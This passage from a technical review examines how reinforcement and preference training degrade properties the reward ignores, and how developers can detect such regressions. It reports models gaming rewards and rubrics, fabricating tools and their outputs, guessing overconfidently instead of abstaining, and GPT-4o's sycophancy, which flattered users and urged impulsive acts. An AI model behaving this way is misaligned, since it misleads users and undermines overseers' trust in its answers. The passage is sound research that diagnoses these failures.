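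The evidence on confidence is more mixed. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a learned preference reward with four random seeds. The model's expressed confidence and its accuracy on open trivia questions stayed at the starting level. When they added a length penalty, responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on the trivia questions, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady.

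Lamparth and colleagues explain this as pressure shifting from one feature to another. If the reward model favours both length and confidence, and a penalty cancels the benefit of length, confidence becomes the easier way to earn reward. Part of the effect may occur simply because hedges and intermediate reasoning take up words. Either way, a developer who checked only whether responses got shorter would have judged the penalty a success.

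### Four methods and five properties

How much a property suffers also depends on how the developer trains on the preferences. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a paper from a student workshop at the EACL conference, compared four methods that started from the same supervised LLaMA-7B model:

- PPO is the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, and uses a separate reward model.
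- DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one directly, without a separate reward model.
- KTO works from single responses labelled as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs.
- ORPO combines a preference term with ordinary imitation of the preferred responses.

The training data combined general instructions with examples about safety. A larger model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, compared each response with a reference answer, and the scores below for factuality, conciseness and proactivity are the share of responses it rated at least as good as the reference. Proactivity means offering a constructive alternative when refusing a harmful request. Diversity measures how much 16 responses to the same prompt differ.

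| Method | Factuality | Conciseness | Proactivity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 0.740 | 0.612 | 0.539 | 0.469 |
| PPO | 0.776 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.480 |
| DPO | 0.765 | 0.431 | 0.940 | 0.474 |
| KTO | 0.797 | 0.401 | 0.863 | 0.459 |
| ORPO | 0.776 | 0.619 | 0.728 | 0.485 |

Safety, the fifth property, rose from 0.86 to at least 0.93 with every method. Factuality and proactivity also rose with every method, and diversity barely changed on this combined measure. Conciseness fell by about 0.2 with DPO and KTO but stayed about the same with PPO and ORPO. Janiak and colleagues link DPO's high proactivity to its long responses, which help when a refusal should come with advice but are too long for an ordinary question.

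Earlier PPO training on the general instructions alone had produced long responses, so Janiak and colleagues suggest that the safety examples weakened the preference for length. PPO may also have preserved conciseness because they tuned its KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, after seeing false refusals rise steeply when it moved further. So the comparison doesn't show that PPO would preserve conciseness if it moved the model as far as DPO did. The conciseness scores are also the least reliable in the study. The judge agreed with human annotators on 63.2% of those decisions, compared with 77.6% for factuality.

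## What rewarding only checkable answers does to other properties

Many of the errors in the previous section came from judges and reward models. A verifiable reward, such as one point for a matching final answer, avoids those errors. But a correct answer gets the point whether the response is clear or muddled, whether it expresses 60% or 99% confidence, and whether or not it follows a request to answer in one sentence. Developers often use such rewards to train *reasoning models*, which write out a long series of steps before they answer.

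Rewarding only checkable answers can still change properties that the reward doesn't measure. A property may change because it correlates with correctness. Training can also change how the model responds to prompts outside the training set, such as requests for help with a crime, because the model uses the same weights for all prompts.

### Why guessing beats abstaining

If a correct answer scores 1 and wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, a model with 10% confidence in an answer does better by guessing. The guess scores 0.10 on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. The same holds at any confidence above zero. If a wrong answer scored −1 instead, the guess would average −0.80 and abstaining would be better.

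Suppose GRPO samples one correct answer, one wrong answer and six abstentions for a hard problem. The wrong answer and the abstentions all get the same negative advantage, so training discourages each abstention as much as the wrong answer. A group with no correct answer gives no signal. The reward can therefore only make abstentions rarer.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether this carries over to unanswerable questions. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems, using PPO and a reward of this kind. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions, two of which were mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information. In one example, the model must find the number removed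 from a set of consecutive positive integers, given that the rest average 35 7/17. The original problem presumably said that the set starts at 1, which makes the missing number 7. Without that detail, 37 also fits, since the set could run from 27 to 44. A conventionally trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Reinforcement learning cut refusal rates by more than 80% in some cases, leaving them below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set and at 16% in the other. To check the cause, Shi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only refusals on those. Three of the models then refused 73 to 90% of the time on the researchers' own test set, so these models could still learn to refuse through reinforcement learning. The fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, still refused only 1% of the time.

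Training a model to imitate another can also make it abstain far less often. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted the factual questions that models left unanswered. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492. A version trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 left 76, and a comparable model trained with reinforcement learning left 63.

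### Invented tools

In a related failure, a model that needs a tool it lacks, such as a weather service, can invent the tool and its output instead of saying it doesn't have one. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, built a test for this from 296 tools. In one version the model has no tools, and in the other it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A judge model checks each response for invented or misused tools.

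They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on tasks that require tools, with and without a written reasoning step before each action.

| | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the increase more to the reasoning step than to reinforcement learning in general. The two runs used the same data, reward and settings, but the run with reasoning improved almost four times as much on the training task. Some of the difference may therefore come from how much training changed the model. A fairer test would compare the two runs at the same task score.

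Failures also rose when the researchers trained the model only on grade-school mathematics, so practice with tools isn't the whole explanation either. They compared the model's internal activations before and after this training, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity stayed above 0.9 on mathematics prompts but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on tool prompts. This fits the idea that training disturbs unscored behaviour, but it doesn't show that the change in activations caused the failures.

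Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off, so the two modes can be compared using the same weights. When an irrelevant tool was available, turning reasoning on raised the 8-billion-parameter model's failure rate from 36.2% to 56.8%. With no tool, the rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of about four questions.

### Confidence

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on competition mathematics and tested it on five benchmarks. They measured its confidence both from the probabilities it gave its own tokens and by asking it for a number.

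Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Overconfidence error includes only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence is uninformative.

| Source of confidence | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Overconfidence error | Discrimination |
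|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities | After | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated number | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated number | After | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Calibration error fell on both measures of confidence, mainly because accuracy rose. Overconfidence error also fell when the model stated its confidence as a number, but on the other measure it rose from 0.312 to 0.362, which Ma and colleagues emphasise. The 0.362 figure is puzzling because, by the paper's formula, overconfidence error is one part of calibration error and can't exceed it, yet calibration error was only 0.248. The researchers may have averaged over only the overconfident groups. If so, the rise means that the remaining overconfident groups became worse, not that overconfidence increased overall.

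The fall in discrimination is better evidence of harm because it appears on both measures. After training, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. But this result depends on the subject. On three coding benchmarks, discrimination rose after GRPO, for example from 0.634 to 0.693 on one version of LiveCodeBench.

Ma and colleagues also argue that overconfidence is built into the reward. They conclude from a proof that, without a term to preserve variety, the best model puts all its probability on a single correct response, although spreading probability over many correct responses earns the same reward. Their more useful result is that if a model is already overconfident and its correct responses tend to be its more confident ones, an update toward correctness also raises confidence, which works against better calibration.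 Their remedy, DCPO, gives confidence a separate reward.

### Instructions and readability

A program can check some instructions, such as a word limit or a required heading, but a reward based only on the final answer doesn't depend on whether the model followed them. Tu and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* and *When Thinking Fails*, as evidence that training for long reasoning makes models follow instructions less faithfully. They add that models follow formats and constraints less reliably as the reasoning gets longer. They also cite work on IFBench, a test with 58 unfamiliar constraints, in which reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improved instruction following. Their review doesn't include new measurements of instruction following.

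Yin and colleagues measured instruction following and found little change. After the tool training that raised the rate of invented tools to 90.2%, their model's score on IFEval, a test of simple instructions, went from 62.4 to 59.8. Its score on ComplexBench, which combines several constraints, went from 60.8 to 59.4. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so the first drop is roughly 14 prompts and could be mostly noise. Yet when the researchers told the trained model not to use any tool it hadn't been given, it still invented one 87.5% of the time. A model's average scores can therefore stay nearly stable while it stops following one important kind of instruction.

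There is less evidence on readability. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* that when DeepSeek trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, the model's responses were poorly structured and mixed languages. Supervised training on examples of good reasoning before the reinforcement learning fixed both problems.

Rewarding only accuracy may make a model's remaining mistakes harder for readers to spot. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used such a reward to train LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, a model that takes both images and text. Its accuracy on questions about images rose from 60.7% to 77.3%. Ten people then judged sentences containing errors from the model's image descriptions, 100 written before training and 100 after. They caught 70% of the earlier errors and 60% of the later ones.

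This can happen even if the trained model has not become more misleading. If training removes mostly obvious errors, the remaining ones will be harder to spot on average. Readers could still be better off if errors became rare enough, but in a separate test of image descriptions, the share that mentioned an object not in the picture fell only from 29.6% to 28.8%. With a drop that small, a reader who misses 40% of errors instead of 30% would probably overlook more errors in total.

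### Safety

The best evidence against a general decline is for safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a theorem and experiments. In the theorem, responses fall into kinds, each with a fixed chance of being correct and a fixed chance of being safe. The theorem applies the exact form of the covariance law with safety as the left-out property, so safety doesn't change if it is statistically independent of success.

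Cho and colleagues assume this independence, which is plausible on a mathematics prompt because nearly every response is harmless. The theorem doesn't cover the greater danger, which is that training on mathematics changes the model's responses to harmful requests through the shared weights.

They also give a worst-case limit for when independence fails, but it can be too loose to be useful. Suppose 40% of the starting model's responses to a prompt are correct, and each kind of response is either always right or always wrong. The researchers set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models. With a penalty that weak, the ideal model gives only correct answers, and the limit on the change in safety is √(1/0.4 − 1) = 1.22. Safety runs from 0 to 1, so it could never change by more than 1 anyway.

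The researchers sent 1,418 harmful prompts to models before and after training on mathematics or code. Reinforcement learning lowered the rate of harmful responses by an average of 3.2 percentage points across all comparisons (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1). The rate rose by about 25 points for two models trained to imitate reasoning examples. The results below are for the largest set of prompts, 1,000 from the BeaverTails collection.

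| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
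| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The improvement in the average comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which began with a very high rate of harmful responses. In the other four comparisons, reinforcement learning raised the rate. Three of these increases are small enough to be noise, but the 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, an increase of about four standard errors. That model changed little on the other four sets of prompts.

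Reinforcement learning did far less damage than imitation here, but it may not leave a well-behaved model exactly as safe as before. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the imitation models came from other teams and were trained on different data. Training on the model's own responses may also have helped protect it, regardless of the reward.

These tests counted harmful answers and didn't cover privacy. Tu and colleagues review evidence that long, visible reasoning can reveal confidential prompts and personal details.

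### When the unchanged property was in the reward

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, by Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), may look like another case in which a property survived training that ignored it. The researchers trained models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. An automatic check scored each diagram on syntax (whether it follows the rules of the notation), readability and semantic quality (how closely it matches a reference diagram). Compared with supervised training alone, readability rose by 0.116 on a 0-to-1 scale for Qwen2.5-14B, and syntax rose by 0.032. Semantic quality fell by 0.018 for Qwen, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.35), and rose by 0.030 for Llama 3.1 8B.

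But semantic quality made up a third of the reward. The study therefore shows that a property can hold steady when it has substantial weight, but provides little evidence about properties left out of the reward. Raising the weight of semantic quality to three-fifths didn't improve Qwen's semantic score, which was 0.019 lower than with equal weights.

Differences this small may not mean much. Rombach and colleagues also ran two mathematically identical versions of the equal-weight reward that used different code. Qwen's semantic quality was 0.584 with one and 0.567 with the other, a gap about as large as the changes above.

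### Does reasoning training increase hallucination?

Researchers disagree about whether training for reasoning itself makes models state more falsehoods, or only does so when developers skip a training stage. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared released reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

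Four of the reasoning models were trained on examples of long reasoning and then with reinforcement learning, and all four were more accurate than their counterparts on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Three models had reinforcement learning without the examples. All three lost 5.6 to 29.9 points of accuracy on TriviaQA, and two also lost accuracy on SimpleQA. Five models were trained only on examples, and their average accuracy over the two sets fell by 0.4 to 9.6 points. Yao and colleagues attribute the losses to incomplete training. They found that incompletely trained models more often repeated the same flawed idea in different words or gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning.

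Li and Ng (2025), in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, reached the opposite conclusion after testing some of the same models, including DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. On three benchmarks, they found far more hallucination after reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning. They examined the errors by hand and found that most came from incorrect reasoning steps. They suspect the reward is the cause, because it scores only the final answer.

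Both findings could be true of the same model, because accuracy and hallucination can both rise when a model declines fewer questions. Suppose a model answers 24 of 100 questions correctly, gets 65 wrong and declines 11. After training, it answers 29 correctly, gets 69 wrong and declines 2.

Figures from Tu and colleagues suggest something like this happened with DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered, and DeepSeek-R1 only 81. But R1 was also more accurate on the questions both models attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), so its gain didn't come only from guessing more often.

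Neither side ran a controlled comparison. The released models differ in size, data and developer as well as in their training stages. The experiments by Yin and colleagues were better controlled, but they didn't include a run that began with examples of long reasoning. Hu and colleagues treated the effect of complete training as an open question in their January 2026 survey. A direct test would train one starting model with and without the examples, apply the same reinforcement learning to both, and count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Until then, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that incomplete training often makes models less accurate on factual questions, while complete training can raise accuracy but may not reduce the number of false answers.

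### Which costs remain under stricter evaluation

Tu and colleagues argue that loose evaluation has exaggerated many of the gains from verifiable rewards. For example, some comparisons give the trained model more attempts per question than the model it is compared with. When they tested released models with the same number of attempts, family of prompts and answer checker, Open-RS3-1.5B scored 30.9% on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, instead of the reported 46.7%. Most other scores changed much less, and some went up.

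Another problem is contamination, which occurs when test questions were already in the training data. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was shown only the first 80% of each problem in MATH-500, an older benchmark, it still answered 58.0% of them correctly. It got none right on the 2025 AIME, which is probably too recent for it to have memorised.

These controls mostly shrink the benefits of training, which makes any harm harder to justify, but they also shrink some of the harms. Comparing models only on questions that both attempted removes the effect of extra guessing. In that comparison, the 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (17.1% against 17.4%) and about as well calibrated (calibration error of 0.600 against 0.591), and DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3. At 14 billion parameters, however, calibration error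 was still higher after reinforcement learning (0.684 against 0.598). Abstentions fell sharply at every size.

Contamination doesn't seem to explain the loss of discrimination that Ma and colleagues found. Discrimination also fell on the 2025 AIME, from 0.796 to 0.742 with confidence taken from token probabilities, although that exam has only 30 problems.

The effect of the choice of judge is less clear. Cho and colleagues used two automatic classifiers of harm, which sometimes disagreed. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B's average harmfulness score on hate-speech prompts fell from 1.25 to 0.89 out of 4 on one classifier, but the share of responses the other marked as harmful rose from 15.7% to 16.9%. Disagreements like this could easily account for a change of two or three points in a safety score, but probably not for a rise in invented tools from 34.8% to 90.2%.

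## Detecting regressions on properties that were not trained

Researchers found most of the regressions described so far by measuring properties that training did not target. A developer can do the same, starting before training, when the plan is easiest to change.

### Checking the starting model's samples

The covariance law suggests a check that takes little compute. The developer samples several responses to each training prompt from the starting model, scores them with the planned reward and every other available metric, and computes each metric's covariance with the reward. If the covariance is clearly negative, the property that metric measures will probably fall during training.

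The developer should compute the covariance separately for each prompt and then average the results. Pooling all the responses can give the wrong answer, for example when half of the summariser's reports are short and half are long.

| Reports | Complete summaries | Brief summaries | Both | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 80% | 60% | −0.04 |
| Long | 20% | 20% | 0% | −0.04 |
| Pooled | 50% | 50% | 30% | +0.05 |

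For either kind of report, complete summaries are less likely to be brief, so training for completeness will reduce brevity. The pooled figure is positive only because short reports are easier to summarise both completely and briefly. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same problem with medical answers. The link between meeting the rubric and making false claims disappeared when they pooled the prompts, because hard prompts led to both lower rubric scores and more errors.

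The developer can use the same samples to roughly estimate what stronger training would do. They keep only the highest-reward response to each prompt and check how these responses differ from the average, as Shapira and colleagues did for sycophancy.

Lu and Jiang's results suggest that the check catches some declines and misses others. They trained one model on prompts with checkable instructions and rewarded it for following them, for helpfulness and for conciseness. The covariance for helpfulness was close to zero, and it was negative on 42% of prompts. Helpfulness fell by 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale, while instruction following rose by 0.19. In a run on mathematics problems, the covariance for accuracy was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts, yet accuracy fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36. It still ended well above where it began, so a developer who compared only the first and last checkpoints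 would have seen only an improvement.

Lu and Jiang averaged their covariances over all of training. A check on the starting model alone uses less information, so the developer should repeat it at later checkpoints.

### Predicting changes from the training data

Developers can search preference data before training for patterns they don't want the model to learn. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, did this for Dolci, the open preference data that Ai2 used to train its Olmo 3 models. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into features. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as refusing a request. For each cluster of related features, they measured how much more often it was active in preferred responses than in rejected ones. This resembles the covariance check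 but uses features instead of metrics, so nobody has to list the properties in advance.

They then trained the model with DPO and compared its responses before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the feature clusters changed (an R² of 0.9), and 58% for changes specific to one kind of prompt. These prompt-specific changes are harder to predict because a kind of prompt often makes up only about 0.1% of the data, roughly 260 of Dolci's 260,000 pairs.

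The analysis showed that many pairs in Dolci favour complying with unsafe requests, often ones presented as fiction. After DPO, the model refused fewer harmful requests, as did three other models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers also found pairs that reward praising users for nonsensical ideas about physics. Goodfire's summary of its research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, reports that scores on general tests of sycophancy barely changed after training, although sycophancy about physics increased. Another cluster rewarded vivid stories in which people pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which a developer would not think to test for.

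Bhalla and colleagues used the same features to make the predictions and to check them, and they sampled the responses on prompts from Dolci itself. The R² of 0.9 shows that training moved the model toward the preferred responses on familiar prompts. It is weaker evidence about new prompts, and it is not a 90% success rate at predicting what users will notice.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) reports more mixed results from an attempt to predict how training would change the ranking of 265 values, such as playfulness or sensitivity about mental health, in Olmo 3 and several other models. The predictions mostly correlated with the actual changes, but the researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive". Many of the values rise and fall with a model's general tendency to refuse, so a method that predicted only this tendency would appear to predict many values. Analysing 1% of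 the data gave similar predictions, which suggests that the examples affecting values were spread throughout it, though a sample that small would contain only two or three pairs from a cluster of 260.

### Monitoring a run

During training, the developer can save checkpoints and score their responses on metrics outside the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with HealthBench. In their medical run with the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450 while the training reward kept rising. A developer who tracked HealthBench could have stopped at step 200.

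However, a held-out metric can have the same gaps as the reward. HealthBench also scores answers against a list of criteria, and about three-quarters of the weight is for including something. In the run with the stronger judge, the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.316, even though judges without a rubric found the trained model's answers to HealthBench prompts less concise and slightly worse overall.

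Those judges can also track changes during a training run. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare successive checkpoints with the starting model without showing it the rubric. In all four runs, the checkpoints kept winning on completeness, but later ones lost more often than they won on correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety.

Strong judges are expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues proposed the *self-internalization gap*, which needs only the model in training. They put the rubric for each of 300 prompts into the model's instructions and sampled ten responses per prompt. They then calculated how probable the model found each response with the rubric in its instructions and without it:

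gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If a response averages −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, its gap is −0.3. The average gap is normally negative because the model wrote the responses with the rubric. It moves toward zero as the model learns to write that way without it.

Across the checkpoints of each run, the gap correlated with the panel's rubric-based score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the training reward peaked at or near the end, even when the panel score had peaked much earlier.

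But the panel's score came from the same rubrics, so this validation doesn't show that the gap reveals harm to properties the rubrics omit. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the gap kept closing until the final checkpoint, yet the panel mostly preferred the starting model's responses when it judged without the rubric. A developer can use the gap to see when a model has stopped learning the rubric, but could not have used it in this run to see that the answers were getting worse.

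### Human testing and the GPT-4o update

People can notice problems that no metric covers. In a blind comparison, raters see responses from the old and new models to the same prompts, in random order and without labels. It helps to ask them for comments as well as a choice, since the complaint about monotony came from the educators' comments on the tutoring plans. In open-ended testing, people use the model however they like and report anything odd.

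OpenAI did both kinds of human testing before it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in April 2025, but still released a sycophantic model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

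OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it and none of the release evaluations tracked it.

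The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the company had just added to the reward. A model trained on such feedback should get good ratings whether or not its answers are better.

The update reached all users on 25 April. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began to restore the previous version the next day. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published its fuller account on 2 May.

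OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress. The company promised to give hands-on testing more weight, planned an optional trial phase for some releases, and said it would announce even subtle updates.

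### How many responses a test needs

Even a well-chosen metric will often miss a regression if the developer tests too few responses. To detect a fall from a share p₁ to a share p₂, the developer needs about this many responses from each model:

7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (the test's *power*). The Python library *evalci* (2026) does the same kind of calculation.

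| Fall in the share of responses with the property | Responses needed per model |
|---|---|
| 50% to 40% | 385 |
| 50% to 45% | 1,560 |
| 10% to 5% | 430 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 |

Detecting a drop in a rare property takes a large sample, even when the property becomes half as common. With 500 responses per model, a fall from 2% to 1% is a change from ten responses to five, which could easily be chance.

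Testing both models on the same prompts makes smaller samples sufficient. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a test that ignores every prompt on which the two models get the same result, and compares how many of the remaining results got worse with how many got better. Suppose 500 of 1,000 summaries are brief before training and 470 afterwards. Without pairing, a fall this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. But suppose only 100 results changed, with 65 summaries losing brevity and 35 gaining it. That many losses among 100 changes would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

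The saving in prompts is largest when few results change. To detect a fall from 50% to 45%, the developer needs about 310 prompts if 10% of results change, and about 940 if 30% do. Kübler and colleagues studied compressed models, which usually stay close to the original. Fine-tuning and random sampling may change many more results.

A model's results can change without the model getting worse. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice without random sampling, 1.3% of its results changed because of rounding errors. Two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B each changed about 9% of results, but only one lost accuracy, by 0.79 points.

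Repeated samples can make a test look more precise than it is. Ten summaries of one report give the developer less information than one summary of each of ten reports, because summaries of the same report tend to resemble one another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Its method treats all versions of a question as one unit, and also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be a false alarm.

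A test for regressions needs bounds set in advance for what counts as no meaningful change, because failing to find a significant fall doesn't prove that a property was preserved. Suppose 50% of 200 summaries are brief before training and 47% of another 200 are brief afterwards. The difference isn't significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 13 points to a gain of 7. A developer who can tolerate a fall of 2 points needs enough data to rule out a larger one.

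### False alarms when testing many properties

A developer who tests 20 unrelated properties, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if none of the properties has changed. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 5% to 0.25%. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) compared models' answers under different personas. Five of its 720 comparisons were significant before such a correction, and two were significant afterwards.

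The correction makes real regressions harder to detect. With 20 properties, the sample needed to detect a fall from 50% to 45% rises from 1,560 to about 2,970 responses per model. *evalci* also offers a less strict method, Benjamini-Hochberg, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the properties it flags. Alternatively, a developer can first screen the properties at the ordinary threshold, then retest only the flagged ones on fresh samples.

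Combining all the results into one test avoids the problem but can hide a fall in a single property. One of the compressed models that Kübler and colleagues tested lost only 0.11 points of accuracy across all benchmarks combined, which was not significant (p = 0.21). But a test of the largest drop on any one benchmark, corrected for the number of benchmarks, was significant (p = 0.014). The second test is more useful for left-out properties because training may harm one without affecting the others.

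### Properties nobody thought to measure

Metrics cannot reveal a change in a property that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors, which no evaluation had flagged. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to examine its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for them to be included in the examination, which found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses.

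OpenAI later found that two-thirds of the goblin mentions came from the 2.5% of responses that used an optional "Nerdy" personality. It compared responses to the same training task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the data sets, the reward for that personality tended to be higher for responses with those words. This was in effect a covariance check, which OpenAI could have run before training if someone had thought to count the words.

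A check limited to the Nerdy prompts would have missed part of the problem, because the habit also spread to responses without that personality. Searching the training data for clusters, as Bhalla and colleagues did, might have revealed the words earlier, but someone would still have had to recognize the cluster as a problem. By the time OpenAI found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and employees who tested it noticed the goblins immediately.

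## Adding the missing properties to the reward

The most direct way to protect a left-out property is to score it during training. If the summariser's outputs get longer, a developer can replace the completeness reward with a weighted sum of completeness and brevity scores. Brevity may still decline, because the brevity score's influence on training depends on its weight, how much it varies and how it correlates with the completeness score.

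### Why a place in the reward is not enough

When half of all summaries were brief, the covariance law required a weight of about 0.29 to keep brevity from falling. That figure assumed a yes-or-no score. Suppose the developer instead grades brevity from 0 to 1 and most summaries score close to 0.5, so that the standard deviation is 0.1 rather than 0.5. If the correlation with completeness stays at −0.41, brevity's variance is 0.01 and its covariance with completeness is −0.02. With a weight of w on brevity and 1 − w on completeness, the covariance of brevity with the reward is

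0.01w − 0.02(1 − w)

which is positive only if w exceeds 0.67. Equal weights would raise brevity under the yes-or-no metric and lower it under the graded one.

Rubrics have a similar problem. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts with the ordinary rubric reward. GPT-5.4 then compared the trained model's responses with the starting model's, without seeing the rubric, and the trained model won only 3.1% of the comparisons. The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric, requiring that all content be necessary and that every claim be correct. The win rate rose to only 4.3%, and responses were still 3.5 times as long as the starting model's.

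Ryu and colleagues also gave more weight to the criteria that penalise unwanted content, an experiment Mahmoud and colleagues had not run. The win rate reached 8.5%. A language model chose the new weights, so larger ones might have worked better, but reweighting cannot help on a prompt whose rubric has no such criteria.

### Nine ways of combining rewards

A fixed weighted sum is the simplest form of scalarisation. Lu and Jiang compared nine methods, five of which work on the rewards, for example by adjusting the reward weights during training. The other four work on the gradients, the directions in which each reward alone would move the model's parameters, and use a compromise between them.

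They trained three small models on mathematics problems for accuracy, clarity and conciseness, using the nine methods and a tenth of their own. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. Interference appeared in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was the objective that fell in all 19. Of those 19 runs, 18 used one of the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the fixed weighted sum caused interference, although one other method failed to learn at all. A developer therefore can't choose a method based on results from a different model.

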